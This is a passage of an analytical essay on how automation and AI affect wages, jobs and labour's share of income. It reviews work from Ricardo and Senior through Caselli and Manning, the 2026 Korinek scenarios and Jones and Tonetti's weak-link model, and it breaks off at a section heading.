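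Whether power looms replaced weavers depends on which weavers one counts. During the nineteenth century, the looms eliminated 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, but Bessen notes that the number of factory weavers increased. For that to happen, factories had to produce more than 50 times as much cloth, and people bought it because it was cheap. Weavers who could run several looms at once also became more valuable, and late in the century their pay rose sharply compared with other workers'.

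Factories took part of that market from handloom weavers, who do not appear in the count of factory jobs. Autor and Thompson quote economic historians who found that factories wiped out the handloom weavers' small workshops quite rapidly after 1815. Working-class living standards took about five decades to start rising. The power loom therefore made factory weavers more productive but put handloom weavers out of business, and the factory weavers' gains came too late to help most of them.

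The same division can occur within an office. Suppose a law firm employs two translators and has just enough documents to keep both busy. A tool that doubles their speed leaves enough work for only one. The translator who stays keeps all her old tasks and does them faster, which fits the definition of augmentation, but her colleague loses his job. If lower prices brought in twice as many documents, both could stay.

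AI tools for programming may divide junior and senior engineers in this way. Writing routine code is one of a senior engineer's simpler tasks but the main skill of a junior one. Autor and Thompson expect the tools to raise senior pay and lower entry-level pay, while possibly increasing the number of people who enter the field. The example of the translators suggests that junior jobs could disappear instead, if senior engineers produce the code themselves and demand for software does not grow fast enough. (The employment data since 2022, which come later, bear on this disagreement.)

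In medicine, AI could benefit less qualified workers. If it can reliably diagnose complex conditions and the law allows nurses to use it, they could take over work that only doctors do now. Nurses' pay could rise while doctors' pay fell, and patients in places without specialists would get better care.

### New work

The examples so far concern tasks that already existed. Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller measured new ones using the job titles that the US Census Bureau adds to its index of occupations. They estimate that about 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in specialities that did not exist in 1940. A later paper by the same four economists, summarised in the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, found that 18 percent of American workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. New work also pays more than additional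 jobs in existing occupations, which the economists attribute to the scarcity of people who know how to do it.

Employers sometimes rename old jobs, so a new title does not always mean a new task. The titles do seem to capture real changes, because Autor and Thompson found that occupations with more new tasks in their descriptions also gained more new titles. But the totals do not show who got the new work. Factory workers who lost their jobs to machines rarely became programmers, and desktop publishing reduced the number of typographers while increasing the number of graphic designers, who needed different skills.

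A more serious objection is that AI may do the new tasks too. The reinstatement effect requires that people do new work better than machines, or at least more cheaply. New tasks used to start out with people because a computer couldn't do a task until programmers understood it well enough to write down its rules. Autor and Thompson point out that AI can learn from examples without anyone stating the rules, which removes much of people's head start.

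How long people keep a new task matters as much as how many new tasks appear. If ten appear each year and people keep each one for thirty years, they have about 300 at once. If machines take over each task after three years, people have only about 30, unless new tasks appear ten times as fast. For a brief period in chess, a person working with a computer could beat either one alone, but the programs soon improved so much that the person no longer helped.

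Autor and Thompson still think that new kinds of human work may emerge, partly because someone has to decide which problems AI should solve and what it should aim for. They also note that people in 1900 could not have foreseen most of today's jobs. That is a fair reason not to rule out new work, but it does not show that people would do it. Deciding what AI should do might also occupy far fewer people than the work AI replaced. Autor and Thompson accept that new expertise may emerge too slowly, or be too hard for displaced workers to acquire, to make up for the losses.

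People would also have less reason to learn tasks that machines will soon take over. New work pays well while few people can do it, but someone who trains for two years to do a task that machines take over a year after they finish has only that year to recover the cost of training.

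## Whether automation can lower wages across the economy

Machines can take work away from one trade while wages in general rise, because lower prices leave customers more money to spend on other people's work. Economists have argued for two centuries about whether machines could lower wages across the whole economy, and much of the argument is about where the capital for the machines comes from.

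### Ricardo's change of mind

David Ricardo at first thought that machines were good for everyone. Workers might have to change trades, but the capital that had employed them would still exist, and its owners would use it to employ people in other work. He withdrew this opinion as far as workers were concerned in the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1821). Its new chapter, "On Machinery", describes how a machine can shrink the fund that pays wages without making its owner poorer.

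His example is a capitalist who farms and manufactures necessities with a capital of 20,000 pounds. Buildings and implements make up 7,000 of it. The other 13,000 is a stock of food and other necessities that supports the workers for a year. In that year they produce goods worth 15,000 pounds, which replaces the stock and leaves a profit of 2,000, or 10 percent of the capital.

One year the capitalist has half the men build a machine. He pays 13,000 pounds in wages as usual, but at the end of the year he has a machine worth 7,500 pounds and only 7,500 pounds' worth of necessities. He consumes his usual 2,000, which leaves 5,500 to support labour.

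| Pounds | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and implements | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Machine | 0 | 7,500 |
| Stock that supports labour | 13,000 | 5,500 |
| Total capital | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Yearly output of necessities | 15,000 | 7,500 |
| Yearly profit | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The capitalist is as rich as before, and his profit may buy more if the machine makes goods cheaper. But if it costs 25 pounds a year to support a worker, the capitalist can now support only 220 workers, down from 520. Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machines often harm them "is not founded on prejudice and error".

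The workers lose because the capitalist builds the machine with funds that would have paid their wages. If he had built it from new savings, he would have had the machine and still had the 13,000 pounds for wages. Ricardo thought this was the usual case, since inventions arrive gradually and mostly attract new savings. He also expected cheaper goods to help capitalists save more, until the demand for labour recovered. He opposed discouraging machinery, because owners would then take their capital abroad, where it would employ nobody in Britain. However, he expected a growing share of new capital to go into machines, so the demand for labour would grow more slowly than capital.

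### Replies to Ricardo

In 1830 the Oxford economist Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, accepted Ricardo's logic but thought the case Ricardo described had probably never occurred. In Senior's version, twenty men produce enough to support 26, and the capitalist has ten of them build a machine that can support only thirteen. If the machine could support thirty, workers would gain as soon as it started running. They would also gain if the capitalist built it with men who had been making his luxuries. Senior therefore blamed any harm to workers on the cost of building the machine, not its productive power. He knew of no country whose total output had fallen because of machinery. By his figures, average annual production of cotton cloth for the British market rose from 227 million yards in 1816–1820 to 400 million in 1824–1828, after the power loom came into use.

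Senior also explained how workers outside a trade could gain from its machines. In Birmingham he saw a device that let one man cut the grooves of as many corkscrews as sixty men had before. Nobody needs sixty times as many corkscrews, so some of the makers must have lost their work. But buyers of the cheaper corkscrews had money left over, and Senior argued that wages elsewhere would rise by as much as the corkscrew makers' wages fell.

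Economists call this the compensation argument. Senior's claim that the gain exactly matched the loss relied on the assumption of a fixed fund for paying wages, an idea economists later abandoned. Without a fixed fund, buyers still have the extra money, but they may spend it on things that take little labour to make. The cotton figures are also inconclusive, because they show a large increase in output, but working-class living standards took decades to start rising.

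### Why technical progress usually raises the average wage

The American economist Herbert Simon gave a more precise answer in a 1965 book. Hardly anyone remembered the book until *an old result on automation and wages* (2019), a post on the economics blog Digitopoly, drew attention to it. Simon started from the fact that, under competition, the price of a product equals the cost of the labour and capital used to make it.

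Suppose an economy makes a single good that sells for 100 dollars a unit, and a new method needs more capital but half as much labour.

| Per unit of output | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 2 | 1 |
| Cost of capital | 40 dollars | 64 dollars |
| Left for wages | 60 dollars | 36 dollars |
| Wage per hour | 30 dollars | 36 dollars |

At the old wage of 30 dollars, the new method costs 94 dollars and earns a profit of 6. Firms that want this profit compete for workers until the wage reaches 36 dollars. Owners of capital cannot keep the 6 dollars, because other savers will supply new machines at the usual return. Workers' share of income falls from 60 percent to 36 percent, but each hour of work pays 20 percent more.

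If everyone works as many hours as before, this outcome requires 3.2 times as much capital, because output doubles and each unit of output needs more capital. An economy that could not save or borrow enough to fund this would be closer to Ricardo's example.

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, proved a version of Simon's result for any number of goods and kinds of workers. The proof is short when there is only one of each. With *R* for the yearly cost of using a unit of capital, including wear, workers receive whatever output remains after paying for capital:

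*wL* = *Y* − *RK*

A better technology raises output, *Y*, even if the number of workers and machines stays the same. Firms then add machines, but the last machine they add produces only as much as it costs to use, so adding it takes nothing from wages. If the cost of using a machine, *R*, does not change, the whole direct gain goes to workers, whether the technology replaces people or helps them. Manning's intuition, in *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology*, is that people can always make more machines but not more workers, and gains go to whatever is in fixed supply.

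The proof shows that when there are many kinds of workers, at least one kind must gain. The average wage also rises if machines do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Caselli and Manning's *Robot arithmetic* (2019), the journal version, makes the slightly weaker claim that wages are "unlikely" to fall for all workers.

### What the result depends on

The first condition is that capital can grow without a higher return. If the return rises, owners of existing capital take part of the gain:

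Change in total wages = direct gain in output − *K* × change in *R*

Suppose the capital stock is worth 3.5 years of output and a technology directly raises output by 3 percent. If the yearly return on capital rises by 0.86 of a percentage point, for instance from 6.5 to 7.36 percent, wages do not change, and if the return rises by more than that, wages fall.

Caselli and Manning treated this as hypothetical because they saw no clear reason for technology to raise the return on capital. Benjamin Moll, commenting on the Digitopoly post, announced a project that would provide a reason. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) argue that people hold more wealth only if it earns a higher return. Automation increases the demand for capital, so the return has to rise, and wages can stagnate even though output grows.

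In the 100-dollar example, a 12 percent rise in the cost of capital would leave about 28.30 dollars an hour for wages under the new method, less than the 30 workers earned before. No firm would go back to the old method, because it could pay only 27.60 at the new cost of capital.

Wages also depend on the price of machines. If machines become scarce, people who already own some can sell or rent them for more. Caselli and Manning construct a case in which a technology makes machines far more useful for producing consumer goods but no easier to build. The average wage can then fall, though the workers who build the machines gain. In that case machines become more expensive relative to consumer goods, whereas in recent decades they have become cheaper.

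The proof also assumes constant returns to scale, which rules out any scarce input besides labour. Land breaks this assumption, as Ricardo recognised when he considered farmers who replace men with horses. In Senior's version, twenty men on a farm grow enough food for 26 people, and five horses could do the work of ten men but eat as much as eight. If the horses replace ten men, the farm still grows 26 portions, but only 18 are left for people. The farmer gains because, after feeding the ten remaining men, he can support eight people working for his personal benefit instead of six. Senior believed this was happening in Ireland at the time. Caselli and Manning's modern equivalent is a robot that needs a rare mineral, where the mineral's owners could collect the gains from automation.

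Competition is the remaining condition. If a few firms came to dominate the economy and kept 10 dollars of every 100 as extra profit, the new method would leave 26 dollars an hour for wages, less than the 30 that the old method paid under competition. A patent on the new machines would not be enough to lower wages, because rivals could still use the old method and pay 30. If firms had always taken the 10 dollars, the new method would still have raised wages, from 25 dollars to 26, so wages fall only if the technology comes with a loss of competition.

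Even when all the conditions hold, the result applies only to average wages in the long run. Some workers can lose a great deal while the average rises, unless taxes and transfers compensate them. Caselli and Manning compare economies that have finished adjusting and do not model the transition. The result also does not cover robots that can do everything a person can, because the supply of labour would then no longer be fixed.

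If workers could move freely between occupations, pay differences would stay the same and all workers would gain. Manning offers some evidence for this from American occupations between 1980 and 2012. Employment changed enormously, but when one occupation grew by 10 percent more than another, its pay growth was at most about half a percent higher. But this average could hide large changes in opposite directions, like those among inventory clerks and accounting clerks. Most of the movement in Caselli and Manning's argument also comes from young people choosing careers, which does little to help a 50-year-old translator.

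### Rising wages with a falling labour share

In Simon's framework, wages can rise while the labour share falls, and Autor and Kausik tried to measure how often that happens. They treat the labour share as something that automation changes, and look for the share at which wages are highest. They prove that under constant returns and competition, this share depends only on capital per worker, *k*.

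The formula is simplest when the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is one, which is close to their American estimate of 0.92:

*w* = *s* × *A* × *k*<sup>1 − *s*</sup>

The table sets *A* to one and compares an economy with plenty of capital with one that has little.

| Labour share | Wage if *k* = 20 | Wage if *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.99 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 2.44 | 0.65 |
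| 0.1 | 1.48 | 0.27 |

Automation that cuts the labour share from 0.6 to 0.3 raises wages by 23 percent if capital is plentiful, but further automation lowers them. If capital is scarce, wages fall from the start because there are too few machines to do the tasks people used to do.

Autor and Kausik fitted a more general formula to American data from 1954 to 2019 and to shorter series from eleven other rich countries. They estimate that the labour share was above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve countries. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the share would have raised the average wage by about 2.4 percent, and the actual decline accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth. The share rose slightly in the other countries, and they estimate that this held wages back.

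These estimates depend heavily on the units. When *k* is one, the formula gives the same output for every labour share, so the units used to measure capital determine where this neutral point lies. Autor and Kausik measure American capital in dollars per hour of work, which makes *k* a few hundred. If they had used thousands of dollars, *k* would be less than one, and with *A* still fixed the simple formula would imply that a falling labour share lowers wages. There is no obvious reason why one dollar of capital per hour should be the neutral point. The theorem is sound and shows that a falling labour share can accompany rising wages, but the 16 percent figure is weak evidence that it did.

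Autor and Kausik also point out that the average wage can rise even when many workers are worse off, and that people who own no capital don't share in the gains that go to its owners.

### The 2026 scenarios

All of these results leave open how quickly capital could grow if AI spread within a few years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers this question in a model of the American economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026. The institute belongs to Anthropic, an AI company with a commercial interest in what people expect of AI, though outside economists including Acemoglu, Autor, Moll and Restrepo commented on a draft.

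The model splits each task into instances. Reviewing contracts is a task, for example, and reviewing one particular contract is an instance. In the middle scenario, AI affects 30 percent of the tasks that people do, weighted by pay, and firms use it on 40 percent of the instances of those tasks. It therefore performs 12 percent of all instances. Each of them becomes cheaper by 0.45 log points, a measure of proportional change that here equals a cut of 36 percent. Since labour starts with 60 percent of income, the gain in productivity is roughly:

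0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

That is about 3 percent, and workers and owners of capital divide it between them:

0.6 × change in wages + 0.4 × change in the cost of capital = gain in productivity

If capital can expand at an unchanged return, as Caselli and Manning assume, workers receive the entire gain and wages rise by 0.032 / 0.6, or 0.054 log points (about 5.5 percent). Korinek and colleagues instead assume that capital expands only if it earns more, and in their model the cost of using it rises by 4.6 percent. Its owners then receive 0.018 of the gain. Calculated exactly, the gain is 0.029, so workers receive about 0.011 and wages rise by 1.9 percent.

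The productivity gain is the same whether AI does an instance of a task alone or helps a worker do it faster, but the amount of capital the economy needs differs. When AI takes over an instance, all the pay for it goes to capital, even if AI is barely cheaper than the worker. Such "so-so automation" therefore raises the return on capital while adding little to output. If AI in the middle scenario cut costs by 0.2 log points instead of 0.45, the average wage in the model would be slightly lower than without AI.

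The paper gives three scenarios for the start of 2030 without assigning them probabilities. "Cognitive" occupations are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of American workers. Percentages with a plus or minus sign are relative to an economy without AI, in which wages grow by about 1.7 percent a year.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
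| Instances of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost cut per instance | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
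| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The average wage rises in every scenario, but in the extreme one it is misleading because it covers only people with jobs. So many people have lost theirs that workers as a group earn just 0.5 percent more than they would without AI, and nearly all of the extra output goes to owners of capital. Pay in cognitive occupations is slightly lower than in mid-2026, and 17.9 percent of the workers from those occupations are unemployed.

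Whether cognitive workers lose mainly pay or jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust. If wages adjusted at once, these workers' pay in the extreme scenario would be 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of them would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, their pay would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but their unemployment rate would reach 24 percent.

Whether the average wage rises depends on the supply of capital. Korinek and colleagues assume a supply elasticity of 3, which means the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the cost of using it, though they also tried other values.

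| Elasticity of capital supply | Average wage, substantial scenario | Average wage, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6% | −9.2% |
| 3 | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| 6 | +3.7% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | +30.1% |

At an elasticity of 1, the average wage falls below its path without AI, and in the extreme scenario it also falls below its present level. The value of 3 is half the long-run figure from Moll and colleagues, which they considered generous, but higher than five years of saving at past rates would imply. Korinek and colleagues defend the value by arguing that firms can build computing capacity in a year or two and raise the money worldwide. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured the elasticity for a change this fast, and a moderately lower value would reverse the paper's conclusion about wages.

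The model also leaves out several things that could make matters worse for workers. It has no recessions or financial crises, and it omits the further layoffs that follow when people who lose their jobs cut their spending. It also assumes that a software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. Other omissions could make the outcome better for workers. The model has no government response, and it ignores improvements in machines that already did their tasks before AI, which could support labour's share of income. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists objections from the outside economists that remain open. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all, and others saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment. More than one thought that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological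 progress.

In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Korinek says that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities and use are growing. That would help distinguish the scenarios, which hardly differ before 2028.

Robotics is the scenarios' most important omission for wages. In the extreme scenario, pay outside the cognitive occupations rises by a third because the rest of the economy produces much more while people still do all the physical work. Capable robots would compete for that work and take away the jobs that displaced office workers are supposed to move into. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason.

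## What could keep human work scarce

In the extreme scenario, physical work pays better because machines cannot yet do it, but that advantage ends when somebody builds a machine that can. Human work could also stay scarce because customers want a person to do it, even if a machine would do it equally well. That preference could last longer, but customers would have to spend enough on human work to cover the wages of a large part of the workforce.

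### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to play as it did when the composer wrote it. Musicians' pay had still risen with everyone else's, because otherwise they would have left for better-paid work. Concerts therefore became more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it also affects haircuts, nursing and teaching.

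Suppose a worker can make ten shirts or give ten haircuts in a day, and labour is the only cost, so a shirt and a haircut have the same price. A better method then raises output to 100 shirts a day. Barbers will leave for the shirt factory unless a haircut now earns as much as ten shirts. If it does, their pay buys ten times as many shirts as before, although they work no faster. Haircuts become more expensive relative to shirts, but a day's pay in either trade still buys ten haircuts.

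Employment also shifts from shirtmaking to haircutting. If customers want one haircut for every shirt, 50 of every 100 workers cut hair before shirtmaking improves, and about 91 do afterwards. Because shirtmaking improved most, it loses most of its workers, which is harmless only if they can learn to cut hair.

### Weak links

The barbers gain because customers will not accept extra shirts in place of haircuts. Within a single product, too, more of one task may not make up for a lack of another. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts that Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model is named after the rubber seals that leaked in the cold in 1986 and caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode. A weak link, or bottleneck task, limits total output however much the other tasks improve.

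A simple weak-link production function is the harmonic mean of two equally weighted tasks. With *M* for the amount of the task that machines do and *H* for the amount of the task that people do:

*Y* = 2 / (1/*M* + 1/*H*)

If pay equals the marginal product, people's share of income is *Y* / (2*H*). In the table, the human task stays at one unit while the other task increases.

| Machines' task | Output | People's share of income | People's income |
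|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 67% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 1.65 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 100% | 2 |

Making the machines infinitely productive only doubles output. People's income quadruples, and the owners of the machines earn nothing, because something in unlimited supply has no price.

A bottleneck protects workers in general only if they can do the bottleneck task. Suppose two people each do one task and earn 0.5, and then a machine takes over one of the tasks and can do it without limit. If the displaced worker can switch to the remaining task, now the bottleneck, output rises to 4 and each person earns 2. If she can't, her colleague still earns 2 and she earns nothing.

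The harmonic mean has an elasticity of substitution of one half. For other values, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a formula for what happens when machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. With *c* for the share of income those tasks used to receive and *σ* for the elasticity of substitution between tasks:

New output / old output = [1 / (1 − *c*)]<sup>*σ* / (1 − *σ*)</sup>

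Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else is 0.5. If cognitive work receives a third of all income, unlimited automated cognitive work would raise output by 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, 50 percent at 0.5, and 238 percent at 0.75, and the gain would have no limit at an elasticity of 1 or more.

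These figures leave out the extra output that the people who used to do the cognitive work would produce if they moved to other tasks. The figures also depend heavily on the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the mean in a review of many estimates for labour and capital. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the one between labour and capital, because firms can also respond to high wages by automating more tasks. By that reasoning, Autor and Kausik's estimate of 0.92 would allow a much higher value. The share of income that goes to computers is small and falling, which suggests a value below one but does not narrow the range much further.

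### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti, his colleague at Stanford, used the weak-link model to work out how much of past American growth came from automation. They started from growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. In private business it averaged 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023.

They also needed to know what fraction of tasks machines had taken over. No statistics on this exist, so they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how much of each one machines did in different decades. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

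When machines take over a task, the same number of workers can concentrate on fewer tasks. At an elasticity of 0.3, this alone would have raised the measured productivity of labour by about 2.4 percent a year (1.7 divided by 0.7). The measured figure is 2.3 percent, so almost nothing remains for people getting better at individual tasks or for other improvements. Jones and Tonetti call this remainder baseline growth. The rest of the growth must have come from machines improving faster than people:

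Productivity growth = baseline growth + capital share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

At a given task, then, the productivity of capital grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. The gap was at least 3 points in all five of the narrower sectors they studied, from 3.2 in agriculture to 9.5 in computers. They find it plausible that people have hardly improved: a graduate today who had to write an essay without a computer would probably do it little better than one in 1950. (Gains from more schooling do not appear in these figures, because the official statistics already count them as a larger input of labour.)

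Firms hand a task to a machine when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. If machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no more tasks after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth. Better looms and lathes would have made a few tasks almost free, but the tasks still done by people would have limited total output.

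The gap is a lower bound because Jones and Tonetti assume that the next tasks to be automated use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as complicated mathematics, tends to be easy for machines, while walking and handling objects, which people find easy, are hard for machines.

ChatGPT's estimates matter more. If machines took over tasks at only half the estimated rate, the gap in private business would shrink to 0.1 of a point. The estimated gap has also changed. It was 5 points when Jones and Tonetti presented the work in February 2026, according to Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*. The pair marked their March version as preliminary. Machines have very probably improved faster than people, but nobody knows by how much.

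### Three futures for the labour share

Jones and Tonetti then extend the model into the future. In the model, automation produces more ideas, which improve the machines and lead to more automation. They consider three possibilities for the last human tasks. The scenarios described here assume that machines improve at their historical pace.

| Future | Human tasks | Long-run labour share | Long-run growth |
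|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Machines eventually do all of them | 0% | Explosive |
| Baseline | They dwindle but never run out | About 64% | Rises very slowly, eventually to 19% a year |
| Incomplete automation | People always keep 3% of tasks | 100% | Falls to about 0.5% a year |

The 100 percent case is the same as the bottom row of the harmonic-mean table. Machine work becomes so plentiful that it costs nothing, and people collect all the income for the few tasks that machines cannot do. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. In the baseline, machines get cheaper at their existing tasks and also take over more tasks, and the two effects on labour's share cancel out.

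At the historical pace, the three paths are almost indistinguishable for 75 years, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. A second set of simulations assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6 percent by 2030, and income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks stayed human. In newer simulations of this faster case, which Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

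Labour's long-run share of income therefore depends on the last few percent of tasks, and seventy years of data provide almost no evidence about them. Jones and Tonetti chose the values for those tasks to illustrate different outcomes, all of which are consistent with past automation.

### When machines can do the last tasks

Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes this timing and predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires. Bottlenecks such as energy would still limit output, but their owners would earn the scarcity income that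 now goes to workers.

This objection is right about who gets the income. The weak-link formula makes some input valuable, but that input doesn't have to be human. Once a machine can do the last human task, competition keeps pay for that task from rising above the machine's cost. At best, people would keep what Restrepo calls supplementary work, which growth does not depend on. Jones and Tonetti would agree, since this is their full-automation case happening early.

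The 2030 date has weaker support. It depends on robots progressing as rapidly as AI has on cognitive tests, and on the remaining work being mostly ordinary hardware engineering. Jones points to self-driving cars, which have taken more than twenty years to develop since a driverless race in the desert in 2005. A robot in a kindergarten would have to be at least as safe as a self-driving car, in a much less orderly place.

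High pay at a bottleneck also attracts people who want to remove it. With machines at ten units in the harmonic-mean table, people receive 91 percent of all income, so a company that automated the human task could sell to nearly the whole economy. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that new ideas in the Jones and Tonetti model raise productivity in general and cannot be directed at the tasks that hold up growth. The model also has no digital workers whose number firms could increase by investing in AI. Both omissions make human bottlenecks last longer than they otherwise might. But Coey also suggests that people and machines may do some bottleneck tasks together. Better machines would then raise the output of the people doing those tasks without making them unnecessary.

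### Spending on human work

If machines can do every task, people can still sell work that customers want from a person. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, calls this the relational sector. In a debate on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he defined it as goods and services where a human's involvement is part of the value. In *What will be scarce?*, he includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, performers, clergy and guides. His opening example is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop.

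Like Senior, Imas starts from the money buyers have left over when goods get cheaper. They spend it on more of some things but not others. In 1900 about 40 percent of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2 percent do, because people bought other things once they had enough food. Imas cites an estimate by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that rising incomes account for over 75 percent of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices for the rest.

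Imas then argues that richer people want more services provided by humans. In a 2022 survey, the top fifth of American households by income spent 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, but the ratio was much larger for dining out, entertainment and education. The economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer households spend a larger share of their money on goods that take a lot of labour to produce. Imas explains this partly through rivalry. People want what others want and cannot have, and that desire can never be satisfied for everyone.

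Hubmer's work also contains the best evidence against the conclusion. Although richer households favour labour-intensive goods, the American labour share fell as the country grew richer, because new technology kept creating uses for capital. Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who predicts that once people have enough horses, cheese and yurts, they will spend all their extra income on singers. A thousand years later, singers still receive almost none of total spending, because people spend their money on newer inventions such as cars and smartphones. A survey at a single date shows what the rich buy from the goods then available, so it is weak evidence of what people will buy when there are new ones.

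Trammell also makes the opposite case, with an example in which people have only a mild taste for human work. They get at most 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods, *K*, and at most one from human services, *L*:

Satisfaction = 10 × (1 − *e*<sup>−*K*</sup>) + (1 − *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>)

If each person has one unit of machine-made goods and one of human services, human services receive about 9 percent of spending. With five units of machine-made goods per person they receive 52 percent, and with ten units about 99 percent, because people then have so many goods that they value even a modest concert more than another houseful of goods. In this example the labour share approaches 100 percent even though nobody needs human work. But the example assumes that machines only make more of the same goods. If AI also invents new ones, the limit of 10 keeps rising, and spending may never shift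 to human services.

Imas replies that his claim is narrower. He accepts that labour's share of income may fall, but expects relational work to remain a substantial part of the economy. He thinks artisans declined because most households were then too poor to turn down a cheap factory shirt, and that demand for handmade goods could recover once everyone can easily afford the factory version. That is possible, though new goods could compete for the same money.

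### What buyers pay for human-made goods

Several experiments test whether people value human work for its own sake. Imas and Kristóf Madarász found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others could not buy it. This is evidence that people value exclusivity, which a machine-made object can also offer if the seller makes only one.

In a later experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent and that of an AI-generated print by only 21 percent. Buyers apparently felt that an AI could always make another. These percentages measure the value of exclusivity, not the whole difference in price between human and AI art.

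Other experiments change only the label. Columbia Business School describes a study with 28 images, half by artists such as Paul Gauguin and Andy Warhol and half by AI in similar styles. Participants generally could not tell which were which. Even so, *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that people valued art more when its label named a human maker, and valued it less even if AI had only assisted an artist. Research by Yunhao Zhang and a colleague, summarised by MIT Sloan, found a similar preference for content that people knew was made by humans, but no aversion to AI content as such. A market for human work of this kind needs labels that buyers can trust, since they cannot tell from the product itself who made it.

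People who value human work more highly do not always pay more for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story by GPT-4. Half thought a well-known author had written it, and the other half knew it came from AI. Participants could then give up part of a 50-cent bonus, or do some typing, to read the ending. Those who knew AI had written the story rated it clearly lower, especially for authenticity, but offered almost as much money and time as the others. This held even for the 36 percent who said they would pay more for human writing.

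The stakes were tiny, and participants had already begun the story, so they may have wanted to know how it ended. The results could also differ because an art print is a single object to own, whereas a story is easy to copy. If so, the premium for human work may be largest where supply is already small, which would limit how many people could make a living from it.

### Chess, concerts, therapy and childcare

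None of these experiments tested personal services, where most relational jobs are. Chess is the clearest case of people still preferring humans after machines became better. Computers have beaten the best players since the late 1990s, but Forethought notes that people still spend more to watch humans play than to watch programs. However, two players can entertain millions of viewers at once, so the sport needs very few players, and the top ones take much of the money.

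Live performance needs more people, since a quartet cannot play in two halls on the same evening, but it has to compete for the audience's time. A theatre ticket often costs more than a cinema ticket, but people spend far more in total on films. Trammell expects that machine-made entertainment could become so good that people would turn down a free ticket to an average concert.

A therapist sees one patient or a small group at a time, so even moderate demand creates many jobs. Patients pay both to get better and to have another person understand them. If AI treated depression more effectively than therapists, some patients would probably switch to it, leaving therapists with those who cared more about being understood by a person. Parents may resist machines in childcare for longer because they want their children to form attachments to people. Childcare also needs many workers, since one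 adult can look after only a few children. But a strong preference for people doesn't guarantee good pay. Childcare is among the lowest-paid work in the United States. Many people can do it, and the fees of a few families have to cover each worker's wage.

### How many jobs, and at what pay

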